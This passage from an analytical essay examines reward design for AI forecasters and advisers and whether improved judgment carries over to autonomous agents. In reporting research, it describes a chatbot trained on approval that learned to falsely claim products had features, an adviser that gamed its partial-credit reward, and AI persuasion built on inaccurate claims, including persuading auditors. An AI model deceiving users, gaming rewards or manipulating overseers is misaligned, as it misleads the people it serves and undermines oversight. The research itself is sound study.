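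OpenForecaster has 8 billion parameters. On 302 later questions from other news outlets, it had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, and was more accurate than a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. Some other large models were more accurate than OpenForecaster.

### Training forecasters to search

Turtel's and Chandak's groups gave the model its articles, so it didn't learn how to find them. In three projects from 2026, the model does its own searching during training, which makes the reward depend on the whole investigation.

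*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) trains models on events that have not happened yet. At 20:00 each day, the system issues 500 questions that should have answers the next day, such as whether Dallas will reach a certain temperature. The model must search the web at least once before it states a probability. The system saves everything the model did, looks up the outcomes at 20:30 the following evening, then computes the rewards and updates the model. After eight days, three small models had generally improved in accuracy, Brier score and calibration. They also improved on multiple-choice and numerical questions, which the training had not included.

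It is hard to know what these models learned to look for, because Han and colleagues didn't block prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as the crowd's estimate of an event's probability. A model could do well by learning to find and copy the price.

In *Do Your Own Research*, published in October 2026, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues removed that shortcut. They took questions from the prediction market Polymarket, hid the prices, and filtered out pages that might reveal the outcome. The model could search up to three times, read pages and look up financial data before submitting a forecast. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model that uses 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time, with a single pass through 2,113 questions. The trained model scored 0.254 on 265 later questions, against 0.256 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the cost.

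The lead is tiny, about half a penalty point over the entire test, though Afifi and colleagues present it as beating the frontier. A single question on which one model said 20% and the other said 80% could create it, and the main results have no confidence interval. Both models also did slightly worse than a forecaster who said 50% every time, while the market's prices scored 0.189. The questions were hard because the researchers kept only those that the market put between 10% and 90%. On the 104 questions closest to 50%, the lead grew to 0.007, still small. Claude Opus 4.5 is also no longer Anthropic's latest model.

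Hiding the prices had a much larger effect. It worsened the scores of the trained and untrained Qwen models by about 0.04 and those of the commercial models by between 0.055 and 0.075. Afifi and colleagues describe this effect as several times any training effect they measured, which makes the doubt about FutureWorld more serious.

Also in October, Ye and colleagues trained a forecaster, AlphaBet, to revisit the same question on several dates before the outcome. They started from GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, and used 1,028 Polymarket events, which the repeated forecasts turned into 3,965 tasks. On each date, the model could search the news published so far, read articles and run calculations.

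Their Brier score adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so it isn't comparable with the scores above. Even on a yes-or-no question, it is twice the usual figure. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), which describes the training environment, notes that giving K outcomes equal probabilities scores 1 − 1/K. On 230 events from March to May 2026, equal probabilities scored 0.771. Training lowered the model's score from 0.731 to 0.626 and raised the share of correct top choices from 41.6% to 50.5%. On FutureX, a separate benchmark, the score fell from 0.612 to 0.528. Training on one date per event lowered the score on the main test only to 0.668. The advantage of training on several dates was greatest for forecasts made more than two weeks before the question closed.

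AlphaBet still forecasts less accurately than the market. On average, it gave the actual outcome about two-thirds as much probability as the market did, up from about half as much before training.

### Calibration, knowledge and evidence

A model can improve its forecasting score by becoming better calibrated, knowing more, or finding better evidence. Each improvement benefits advisers and agents differently, so it helps to separate them as far as the experiments allow.

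Better calibration explains a little over half of the improvement, according to a rough estimate from Turtel's figures. If the untrained model's calibration gap had been 0.218 on every forecast, miscalibration would have added the square of that, about 0.047, to its Brier score. The trained model's gap of 0.104 would have added only 0.011. The true share could be higher or lower because the gap varied between forecasts.

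Good calibration doesn't require much understanding. Ana, in the earlier example, was perfectly calibrated but couldn't tell likely events from unlikely ones. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that training on outcomes alone may encourage models to rely on how often such events happen. It adds that rewarding a single outcome can produce reasoning that merely rationalizes what happened.

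Ye and colleagues separated evidence from its interpretation directly. They saved the articles that the trained and untrained models had found, then asked each model to forecast from both sets without searching. The table gives the resulting Brier scores, where lower is better:

| Articles available | Untrained model reads them | Trained model reads them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.801 | 0.765 |
| Those the untrained model found | 0.702 | 0.642 |
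| Those the trained model found | 0.686 | 0.628 |

Better articles improved the untrained model's score by 0.016, and better interpretation of the same articles improved it by about 0.06, so roughly a fifth of the gain came from gathering evidence. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also forecast about 0.01 better with the trained model's articles. But GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.623 with the untrained model's articles, slightly better than AlphaBet did with its own, so a stronger general model could do as well without any of this training.

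World knowledge is the hardest to isolate. The trained model did better even when given no articles, which could reflect better calibration, better general expectations, or facts it learned from the training period. A model trained on events up to February 2026 would know more about the world in March. Lee and colleagues point out that what a model learns this way may not last, since a model trained on economic data from a boom might forecast badly in a downturn.

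Calibration transfers most clearly to other tasks. Chandak and colleagues tested OpenForecaster, without giving it any articles, on SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions, and on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which test knowledge and reasoning in science and other subjects. Its calibration improved on all three. They suggest that this could be used to reduce false answers, for example by substituting "I do not know" for any answer whose probability is below 10%. That would be valuable in an adviser, because a person needs to know when to look for a second opinion.

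None of the five projects' main experiments tested whether forecasting training transfers to other agent tasks, such as fixing software or ordering supplies. An agent could use calibrated forecasts to plan, but these results don't show how much it would gain, so they can't establish that a forecasting reward passes the relative test for a differential signal.

### How the reward teaches agent skills

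The more recent training also teaches skills that any agent needs. The model has to write useful search queries, judge which pages to open, call its tools correctly and finish the task. AlphaBet loses reward if it calls a tool that doesn't exist. In Afifi's setup, a model gets a reward of 0.55 if it never submits a forecast and 0.75 if it answers 50%. The untrained model submitted a forecast 79% of the time, and the trained model almost always did.

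The trained model also searched less, making 2.25 attempts per question instead of 3.8. Afifi and colleagues interpret this as discipline, since the model no longer repeated searches that had returned nothing. But fewer searches aren't always an improvement. When Ye and colleagues applied OpenForecaster's training method to GLM-4.5-Air and then let it search, it made 8.3 tool calls per forecast instead of 12.4. It scored 0.765 on their main test, worse than the untrained model's 0.731, though the confidence intervals overlap, and it did better than the untrained model on FutureX.

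The comparison suggests that developers can partly choose what a model learns from the reward. Training with supplied articles mostly improves how the model interprets evidence, and may even make it a less thorough researcher. Training with search improves both its interpretation and its research. It also produces the better forecaster, so developers who want accurate advice have a good reason to train with search, even though that does more for agents.

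These forecasters used only some of the skills an agent needs. They could search, read and calculate, but they didn't buy anything, send messages or change anyone's files. They got no practice at recovering from an action that had gone wrong.

### AI against human forecasters

At the start of 2026, the best human forecasters still outperformed AI models. In February, Metaculus (2026) announced that its professional forecasters were ahead and projected that their lead might last until mid-2027. Superforecasters also ranked above AI models in the Forecasting Research Institute's table discussed earlier.

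The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from several developers had probably closed the gap sooner than that. AI had already matched superforecasters in May on questions generated from data such as economic statistics. By the time of the July analysis, CassiAI's system had also become the first AI system to rank above the median superforecast on questions from prediction platforms. Parity here means that the institute could no longer statistically distinguish the systems from superforecasters, which doesn't show that they are equally good.

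On 5 September 2026 an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, with people third and fourth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

Tournaments are a weaker test than they appear to be. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen compares these results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head contests. Results also vary widely between systems. A bot that Metaculus built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 placed 33rd in the spring 2026 Cup, according to *ai forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say*. It finished ahead of most entrants but in the lower half of those who forecast regularly.

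The winners' success comes mostly from things other than forecasting rewards. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes the leading systems as usually ordinary frontier models with scaffolding that guides them through a long research process. One of them used three subagents and read sixteen websites within two minutes. Hindustan Times mentions other methods, such as combining models from different companies and buying data that the public models can't easily reach. The forecaster at Preseen thinks the main advantage is speed, because an AI can find historical base rates for almost every part of a question where a person would have to rely on intuition. If so, AI may have caught up at forecasting partly because it needs less judgment.

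These specialized systems may also have a short lead. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them. If so, a forecasting signal would have little time to pass the early test.

### Questions that resolve late or never

Astral Codex Ten asked one of these systems whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Within five minutes, it estimated a 7% chance that the rate of US respiratory infections would halve by then. Nobody will be able to score that forecast for years, so it can't supply a reward now.

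The training described above uses questions that resolve over much shorter periods. Han's resolve in a day, and the system still discarded about 36% of them because it couldn't find the answer in time. Turtel's resolve within days or weeks, and Afifi's within 90 days.

Using old events doesn't solve the problem, because a current model may already know the answer to a 2016 question about the world in 2026. To train a model on ten-year forecasts with real outcomes, a developer would need one that knew nothing of the past ten years. Lee and colleagues consider training older models, whose knowledge stops earlier, but these are less capable and less informed about recent trends. Important long-range events are also rare. A presidential election comes once every four years, and each differs from the last, so a model has few comparable cases to learn from.

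Developers can use substitutes for the outcome. Lee and colleagues propose rewarding a forecast by its closeness to a later market price. If a market's estimate for an event in 2035 rose from 20% to 60% over the next year, a forecast of 50% made today would earn a higher reward than one of 10%. The later price is informative because it reflects that year's news. Where no market exists, they suggest using a later forecast by the same model, even for questions with no clear resolution, such as whether ChatGPT has been good for English education. But any errors in that later forecast would carry over into the reward.

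Consistency is another substitute. If a model gives 30% to an event happening by 2028, it should give 70% to it not happening by then. Chandak and colleagues applied such checks to questions running up to 2028, and training improved OpenForecaster's results by 44% on one measure and 19% on another. They cite earlier work which found that consistency correlates with forecasting skill. But consistency doesn't guarantee skill, because a model that gives 5% and 95% is as consistent as one that gives 30% and 70%.

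Many questions that matter to a decision-maker are conditional, such as how a new policy would affect crime compared with leaving the old one in place. These questions never resolve in full, because the decision-maker sees only the outcome of the option they chose. A hospital that orders extra saline, for example, never learns whether it would have run short without it. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and the institute is now preparing a better test.

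## What rewards for advice and deliberation teach a model

A forecast eventually meets an outcome, but advice goes to a person who may follow it, ignore it or misunderstand it. Before developers can reward good advice, they have to choose what to score. They can attach the reward to any of five things, which would work out like this for the hospital manager ordering saline:

| What earns the reward | Who scores | What would score well |
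|---|---|---|
| Immediate approval | The manager, on reading the advice | An answer that sounds helpful and sure of itself |
| Approval in hindsight | The manager, after seeing what followed | Advice the manager is still glad of in spring |
| The result of a conversation with a simulated user | A program or another model that examines the finished work | A complete order plan after few messages |
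| The quality of the assisted decision | A check on what the manager decided | An order close to what the hospital turned out to need |
| A group's endorsement | The group's members, or a model that predicts their votes | A purchasing policy that doctors, accountants and storeroom staff all accept |

Developers often use a judge model instead of a person to score other models' outputs. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that giving judge models rubrics, or written criteria for good output, has extended this kind of training to tasks that no program can check.

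### Approval now and approval later

*RLHS*, short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), compared immediate approval with approval in hindsight. In its main setting, a shopper chooses among three products and needs one with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot can see the full table of features, so the shopper has to ask. Buying nothing has a utility of 0, and buying an unsuitable product has a utility of −1. The utility of a suitable product is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable product scores 1.

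A large language model played the shopper and compared pairs of conversations, 10,000 of them for training. In one version it judged them as soon as the shopper had decided, and in the other it first learned whether the purchase met the shopper's need.

Immediate approval taught the chatbot to deceive. In one example it claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did, while the chatbot trained with hindsight admitted that none did. As training on immediate approval went on, the simulated shopper's satisfaction rose and its utility sank below zero. Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people:

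| Measure | Trained on immediate approval | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

On average, the people advised by the first chatbot would have done better to buy nothing. Yet the ratings they gave immediately afterwards were as high as everyone else's, so a developer who looked only at those ratings would not have noticed the problem.

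The explanation lies in whose expectations enter the score:

immediate score = average utility over what the shopper *believes* will happen

hindsight score = average utility over what the simulator *generates*

The chatbot's claims can change the shopper's beliefs. Suppose a listing doesn't include the resolution, and the simulator gives the television a 20% chance of being 8K. If the chatbot claims the television is 8K, a trusting shopper expects a utility of 1 and approves. In hindsight, buying is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6 on average, so the chatbot does better to admit that the resolution isn't listed, even if the shopper then buys nothing.

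Liang and colleagues point out that this works even with an imperfect simulator, because what the chatbot tells the shopper doesn't change what the simulator generates. But the simulator's mistakes still matter. If it wrongly put the chance at 70%, the average would be 0.4, and training would favor talking the shopper into the purchase.

Training on hindsight probably helped advisers more than agents here. The chatbot could already see which televisions were suitable, and an agent with the same table and permission to buy could have picked one without learning to be honest. As with the trading model that doesn't disclose its hypotheses, the training mostly elicited information the model already had. Some of the benefit may have extended beyond this task, since the hindsight model also scored 0.50 on a separate hallucination test, against 0.44 before training and 0.43 after training on immediate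 approval. Inventing fewer facts would help an agent too. In a case like the saline order, where nobody has a table of answers, hindsight would also have to teach the model to predict the winter, which is just as useful to an agent.

Ratings given in hindsight also miss some bad advice. In the experiment with people, participants who didn't buy anything learned nothing more, so they couldn't later give a chatbot a lower rating for talking them out of a good television.

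### Conversations with simulated users

A reply that asks a good question looks worse than a reply that answers, if the scorer sees only that one reply. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, therefore scored each reply by where the conversation went next. For a writing task, GPT-4o-mini played a user who had a particular article in mind, and continued the conversation for a few turns. A program measured how closely the resulting document matched that article. A judge model added credit for engagement, and the trainer subtracted a penalty for length:

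reward = match with the goal + engagement − length penalty

The reward for the reply was the average over several simulated continuations. Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, this way and compared it with the same model told to ask questions. The trained model scored only slightly higher on matching the goal article (36.8 versus 35.0), but much higher on engagement (92 versus 62). After training on coding conversations alone, the model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions in an unrelated test, up from 16%. It also asked unnecessary questions more often, and the share of clear questions it answered directly fell from 90% to 72%.

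The researchers then asked 201 online workers to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants. Those who used the trained assistant were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time than those who used the original model. One user of the trained assistant praised it for "making you think of things you never thought of".

The reward doesn't measure the person's share of the work, even though the approach sounds like augmentation. The length penalty also counts what the user writes, so the penalty is smaller when the user writes less. The reward encourages the model to ask for information only the user has, such as the tone they want, but not to leave them any of the writing once it has the answer.

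Suppose a student would earn 5 out of 10 for an essay she wrote alone. She would earn 7 if an AI questioned her argument and pointed out gaps while she drafted, and 8 if the AI wrote the whole essay. Rewarding the AI for the grade they achieve together therefore favors writing the essay for her. Training would then produce an AI that writes essays by itself, even if the training were called collaboration, and an agent could use that skill with no student present. The reward doesn't count her next unaided essay, which might earn 6 if the AI had coached her on the first but still only 5 if the AI had written it.

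It is unclear whether a reward like CollabLLM's helps advisers or autonomous agents more. Asking better questions helps both an adviser and an agent that settles its instructions at the start and then works alone for a day. The agent also benefits from whatever the model learned about writing, coding or mathematics. Moreover, the simulated user is a language model with a language model's knowledge, so a reply that helps it may not help a person.

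### The decision a person makes

Developers can avoid part of the essay problem by scoring a decision that the person still makes. But as *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) observes, they typically train a model for its own accuracy and ignore how a person combines its recommendation with their own judgment.

The two aims can favor different models. Suppose the hospital manager places 100 orders, 80 routine and 20 unusual. Alone, the manager gets every routine order right and every unusual one wrong, and knows to ask for help only with the unusual ones. Model A is right about all the routine orders and 5 of the unusual ones. Model B is right about only 55 of the routine orders but all 20 unusual ones. As an agent, A gets 85 orders right and B gets 75. With A's advice the manager gets 85 right, and with B's advice all 100. A reward for the model's own accuracy would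 therefore favor A, while a reward for the manager's decisions would favor B.

The natural way to express this second aim is an uplift reward:

uplift reward = value of the decision with the advice − value of the decision without it

Subtracting the value without advice doesn't change which advice scores best on a given decision, because that value is the same whatever the AI writes. Say that the manager would be right 60% of the time alone, 70% after one piece of advice and 75% after another. The second beats the first by five points whether or not the trainer subtracts 60 from both. Under group relative policy optimization, the 60 cancels out of the update. In the essay example, the AI would still write the whole essay, because the uplift would be 3 for writing it and 2 for coaching.

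The baseline shows when advice would make things worse, which matters if the AI can stay silent. It also helps test a developer's claim of success, since people might have decided well without the product.

*ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward close to this one. Its model reads a document alongside an existing recommendation, such as a radiology report alongside a vision model's estimate of heart trouble, and lists findings that the recommendation missed. The reward is how much those findings improve the best possible decision, compared with a baseline of having the recommendation alone. A finding that isn't in the document earns nothing. If no finding would help, the model earns the full reward for listing none.

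The reward assumes an ideal decider, so Guo and colleagues also tested it with 232 people, who judged whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. A judgment counted as right if it matched the majority of a large pool of raters. Everyone saw the verdict of one demographic group of raters. With only that verdict, people were right 49.8% of the time. When they also saw the trained model's findings, they were right 60.9% of the time. With direct predictions from another model instead, the figure was 48.2%, although those predictions carried the most information for an ideal decider.

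That last result is encouraging for anyone who hopes to favor advisers. An agent can act on a good prediction, but these people gained nothing from one until somebody turned the evidence into a form they could use. But language models benefit from such findings too. In a separate test, a model predicted which scientific papers a conference had accepted, and the findings raised its accuracy from 76.6% to 78.9%. The gain was smaller than people's, but the tasks were different, so the two figures can't be used to compare people with agents. Guo and colleagues suspect that an agent trained directly on the same data would already have learned these relationships and would gain less, but they haven't tested this.

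Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, went further and fitted the reward to what real people did. Their task was to tell whether a person or an AI had written a Reddit post. The method had three steps:

1. Over four months, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 judgments, each with the help of hints such as "look for informal emotive language". The hints came from leading commercial models and were nearly useless, since people were right 51.3% of the time.
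2. The researchers trained a small neural network on these judgments to predict how likely a person was to call a post AI-written, given the post and the hints. On posts it hadn't seen, it predicted individual choices with 71.0% accuracy. The highest possible was about 73%, because people who saw the same hints disagreed.
3. They trained Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters, to write hints that made the correct judgment likelier according to this network. If q is the predicted chance of a correct judgment, the reward was 1 + log q, with a floor of −5, so hints that led people confidently astray cost the most.

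In a randomized experiment, 693 people then judged new posts with hints from this model or from one of three others. All four began as the same model and differed in their training:

| What the training rewarded or imitated | Estimated accuracy of the people advised |
|---|---|
| Correct decisions by people, as predicted from real human choices | 63.7% |
| Correct decisions by people, as predicted from a language model playing a person | 55.1% |
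| The model's own correct verdict | Below 55.1% |
| Hints that a judge model preferred | 51.0% |

The third row is the kind of verifiable reward that developers use to improve agents. It helped people taking advice much less than a reward aimed at their decisions did. This is the closest thing so far to direct evidence for a differential signal. But the experiment measured only people's accuracy, not how much each kind of training improved the model's own verdicts, and the relative test needs both. It also had no group without hints, so it compares advisers with each other but doesn't measure how much any of them improved people's accuracy over having no hints.

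The second row shows a risk of using models to simulate people. Qwen 3.6 identified 76.4% of posts correctly when it played the participant, whereas real participants' accuracy was close to chance. Because the model could already recognize AI writing, its results couldn't show which hints would help people who lack that ability. CollabLLM's simulated user and the simulated shopper may have the same weakness, but in both cases the researchers later tested the trained model with real people.

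The hints may also have steered people more than they taught them. The format ruled out stating a verdict, but Shu and colleagues acknowledge that wording can imply one. In their example, a hint could describe the phrase "pumped but pretty nervous too" as a neatly balanced contrast, which suggests a machine, or as informal emotional language, which suggests a person. A model that is good at spotting AI text could therefore raise people's scores by implying its own verdict. People would decide better as long as the model was right, but they would have learned nothing they could use without it.

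*How to Train Your Advisor* (2025) describes models trained to advise other models rather than people. On a set of tax problems, GPT-4.1 mini was right 64.8% of the time alone, 52.0% with an untrained adviser and 76.8% with a trained one. The trained adviser thus raised another model's accuracy by 12 points. A reward for better decisions favors people only if it measures people's decisions, and even then the resulting advice may also help AI systems.

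Measuring decisions is expensive, so developers are tempted to reward something cheaper to measure. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) trained an adviser for an AI agent that answers finance questions. Each run of the agent took about four minutes and cost about a dollar, so the reward was based on comparing the adviser's recommendations with a teacher's, without running the agent. The reward rose from 0.57 to 0.74 during training. But the adviser had learned to recommend the same method for almost every question, because that alone earned most of the partial credit, and the agent did worse with its advice than before this round of training. Measuring the decisions of human clients costs more than a dollar each time, which gives developers a stronger incentive to reward a substitute.

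### What a group can endorse

When a group deliberates, there may be no correct decision to score. A developer can instead reward a model for statements that the group's members are willing to endorse.

The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in *Science* in 2024. Members of a small group each wrote down their opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements meant to express their common ground, and a second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The members criticized the winning statement, and the system revised it. Across experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Group members' views also tended to move closer together.

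A model trained to win a group's endorsement has to work out what each member cares about and write a statement that respects their different views. Group endorsement is harder to win by flattery than one person's approval, because flattering one side annoys the other. But a group can share a mistake or agree on a statement that settles nothing. For example, five residents who disagree about closing a library may all endorse a promise to spend public money wisely.

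The reward also depends on how the trainer combines the residents' scores. Suppose three of five residents give draft A a 9 and the other two give it a 2, while all five give draft B a 6. A has the higher average, 6.2 against 6.0, and would win a majority vote. B wins if the reward is the score of the least satisfied member. Data cannot determine which rule is right, because that depends on how much a majority may impose on a minority.

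This skill seems more useful to advisers than to autonomous agents, because mediation requires a group and an agent repairing software doesn't have one. But an agent that negotiates contracts could use the skill to find the least that each party will accept. No experiment has measured how much of the skill carries over.

### When acceptance is the reward

Approval and endorsement both reward the AI when people accept what it tells them. Whether this trains good advice or persuasion depends on how well people can tell good advice from bad.

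Suppose the AI's recommendations on saline are right 60% of the time, and the manager accepts 80% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones, or 56% overall. If the AI learns to check suppliers' records and becomes right 70% of the time, acceptance rises to 62%, so rewarding acceptance encourages checking. Now suppose the manager can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones and accepts half of everything. Then checking records doesn't increase the reward. If citing ten more facts, true or not, would raise acceptance to 65%, training will teach the AI to cite them.

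The evidence suggests that people are often in the second position. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a June paper with a September follow-up, reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or human persuader, and rated it again. The AI systems were commercial models instructed to persuade by providing information.

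In the two main experiments, AI moved people about 14 points further than a neutral chat did. It beat random members of the public by 8.2 points, winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6 and professional canvassers by 5.9. It beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, though they had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. When 43 of the debaters returned after coaching with the AI that had beaten them, it still led by 4.1 points.

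The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers limited it to human speed and length, about 50 words every minute and a half instead of nearly 300 at once. The number of factual claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far people moved, while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for 75%. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that earlier work also found that factual richness mattered more than tailoring messages to the individual, although studies of tailoring conflict.

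Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Rewarding a model for how much users feel they have learned would therefore do little to discourage it from making things up.

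In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had chatted with Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21 pence more than a comparison group, and those who had chatted with professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more. The effect on donations was gone after four and a half months. Among people who answered again five to ten months after the attitude experiments, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

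The researchers prompted these models to persuade and did not train them on acceptance, so the study doesn't show what such a reward would do. It does show that a commercial model can already persuade when prompted, so training on acceptance would only have to make it do so habitually. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that dense, accurate information could leave people better informed, and some of the models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders. But if audiences can't screen out false claims, accuracy depends on whoever builds and deploys the model.

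Agents would gain more than advisers from this training. Persuasion alone doesn't improve the manager's order, but it would help an agent that needs the manager's approval for a purchase. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention AI systems with bad objectives persuading the people who audit them. By the relative test, a reward for acceptance could be worse than ordinary training, since it might raise what agents can achieve while lowering the quality of assisted decisions.

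Forethought calls the general danger "epistemic misalignment", in which powerful tools, perhaps trained to satisfy their users, lead people's thinking away from the truth without anyone noticing. This can happen even if the tools don't seek power or plan to deceive. In one of Forethought's examples, a society relies on AI advice to decide whether digital minds are conscious. The society might be satisfied with its reasoning and still hand the future to minds that feel nothing, or mistreat minds that do feel.

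Hindsight can't correct this kind of error, because no later event would reveal it. Forethought says it has no clear picture of the solution. It suggests looking for ways to train models against each other (self-play) that researchers have some reason to believe lead toward truth. It also suggests starting now to collect human judgments about what wise decisions look like, since more AI labor may not speed up that work.

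## How improved judgment reaches autonomous agents

A developer who trains a better adviser can strengthen agents without meaning to. Anyone with access to the model can put it in a loop that carries out its recommendations. An agent can use the adviser's forecasts to compare its options. A model that has learned to tell good advice from bad can score agents while they train. Training an adviser on people's corrections to its drafts can teach it to work without human correction. These routes depend on different conditions, so agents may get nearly all of an improvement in judgment through one route and very little through another.

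### Carrying out the advice

The most direct way to turn an adviser into an autonomous agent needs no further training. A program prompts the adviser for the next step, carries it out, adds the result to the conversation and repeats the process. The saline agent described earlier works this way.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave an early account of why this is so easy. Advisers and agents both first calculate which action would do most for some goal. A "tool", his word for an adviser, then summarizes the calculation for a user, while an agent executes the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows, they can use it to build either kind of system. Karnofsky found this reassuring because it meant that very capable AI could remain a tool, much as Google Maps lists routes but doesn't drive the car. But the same separation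 is a problem for anyone hoping to favor advisers, because a reward that improves the calculation improves it for agents too.

Gwern Branwen answers Karnofsky in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay most of whose examples predate chatbots. Part of the answer is economic. People want to arrive, not to receive good directions, and a person in the loop limits how fast anything can go:

time per decision = the AI's time + the person's time

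If a person and an AI each take ten minutes on a task, making the AI instant only halves the total time. Branwen applies this to high-frequency trading, where a human overseer who accounts for half the delay would stop a firm from trading more than twice as fast. Better AI judgment increases the pressure to remove the person. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, people at first chose most of the moves. Later they picked among the program's suggestions, and from around 2007 teams increasingly lost because the human had made a mistake, sometimes a misclick.

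*Tools want to become agents* argues that an AI adviser may also recommend that its user let it act. The adviser has to find the best plan within its user's resources, and it is itself one of those resources, perhaps the most effective.

Branwen also argues that agents will think better, because they can decide which part of a problem to examine, how long to work on it, what to look up and which data to learn from next. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from records of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. Self-play then took it into positions that no human game had contained, and made it superhuman. The best agent also can't be worse than the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions. It can therefore match any tool where action is useless and beat it where action helps.

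As Branwen notes, the proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting. It also proves less about autonomy than it seems to, because a system can choose thousands of search queries, each of them an action, and still leave every decision about the hospital to the manager. The forecasters that learned to search work this way. The essay makes a good case that the best adviser will have some of an agent's skills, but a weaker case that it will need an agent's authority.

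Another objection is that language models get most of their intelligence from learning to predict a fixed body of text, without taking any actions. Branwen was struck by how well GPT-3, an early language model, could imitate agents after only this training. If the objection is right, agents won't outthink advisers, but they will still benefit from any improvement in the models they share with advisers.

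In 2019 Eric Drexler argued, in Branwen's summary, that narrow tools would win economically despite the advantages of agency. If that happened, improved judgment would not reach autonomous agents by this route. A hospital whose forecasting tool could only predict supply needs, for example, would have little to run in a loop as an agent. But so far, at least in forecasting, the leading systems are mostly general models with extra scaffolding.

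An agent in a loop can gain more from better judgment than a person does. Suppose a job takes twenty steps, any wrong step ruins it, and errors are independent. An agent that is right 95% of the time at each step finishes 36% of its jobs, and one that is right 98% of the time finishes 67%. A person who follows the same advice but catches half of the errors goes from 60% to 82%. The agent gains 31 points and the person 22, because the person was already correcting some of the mistakes that training removed. Real agents can often undo a wrong step, which makes both gains smaller.

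Some of what an adviser learns does get lost in the loop, such as how to phrase a hint for a human reader.

### Forecasts inside a planner

An agent can also use forecasts the way a careful manager would. It lists its options, predicts what would follow from each, and takes the one with the best average result:

value of an option = sum over results of (chance of the result if the agent takes the option × value of the result)

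A reward that improves the probabilities should therefore improve the choice. There is good evidence that agents benefit from learning to predict the effects of their own actions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, trained small language models in eight simulated environments, including a shopping site and a travel planner. The method has four steps:

1. At each point in an expert's demonstration, the model proposes several other actions.
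2. The environment carries out each one, and the researchers record what appears next, such as an error message after an invalid date.
3. The model trains to predict that next observation from the situation and the action.
4. The model then trains to imitate the expert, as it would have done anyway.

None of this requires a reward. In a variant called self-reflection, the model compares the result of the expert's action with the results of its own alternatives, writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better, and trains on the explanation and the action together. The table gives success rates for Llama-3.1-8B in six of the environments:

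| Environment | Imitation only | With prediction | With self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| ScienceWorld (laboratory procedures) | 54.7% | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries with constraints) | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| Tau-Bench (tasks that need several software tools) | 35.9% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
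| WebArena-Lite (realistic websites) | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

Both variants beat imitation for all three models in all eight environments. Prediction also helped on unfamiliar tasks, raising the same model's success on a harder part of ALFWorld from 63.3% to 78.1%. In the three environments where Zhang and colleagues added reinforcement learning afterwards, the models that had learned from their own actions outperformed those that had only imitated. The gains depended on seeing real consequences, because when the model instead wrote reasons for the expert's actions without trying any alternatives, its success on WebShop fell from 47.3% to 25.0%.

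Collecting this data may not require an expert. *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) rebuilt the prediction method as a baseline, using only the model's own attempts. The model tried each task four times, and the researchers took three actions and their results from the best attempt, so collecting such data takes only computing time.

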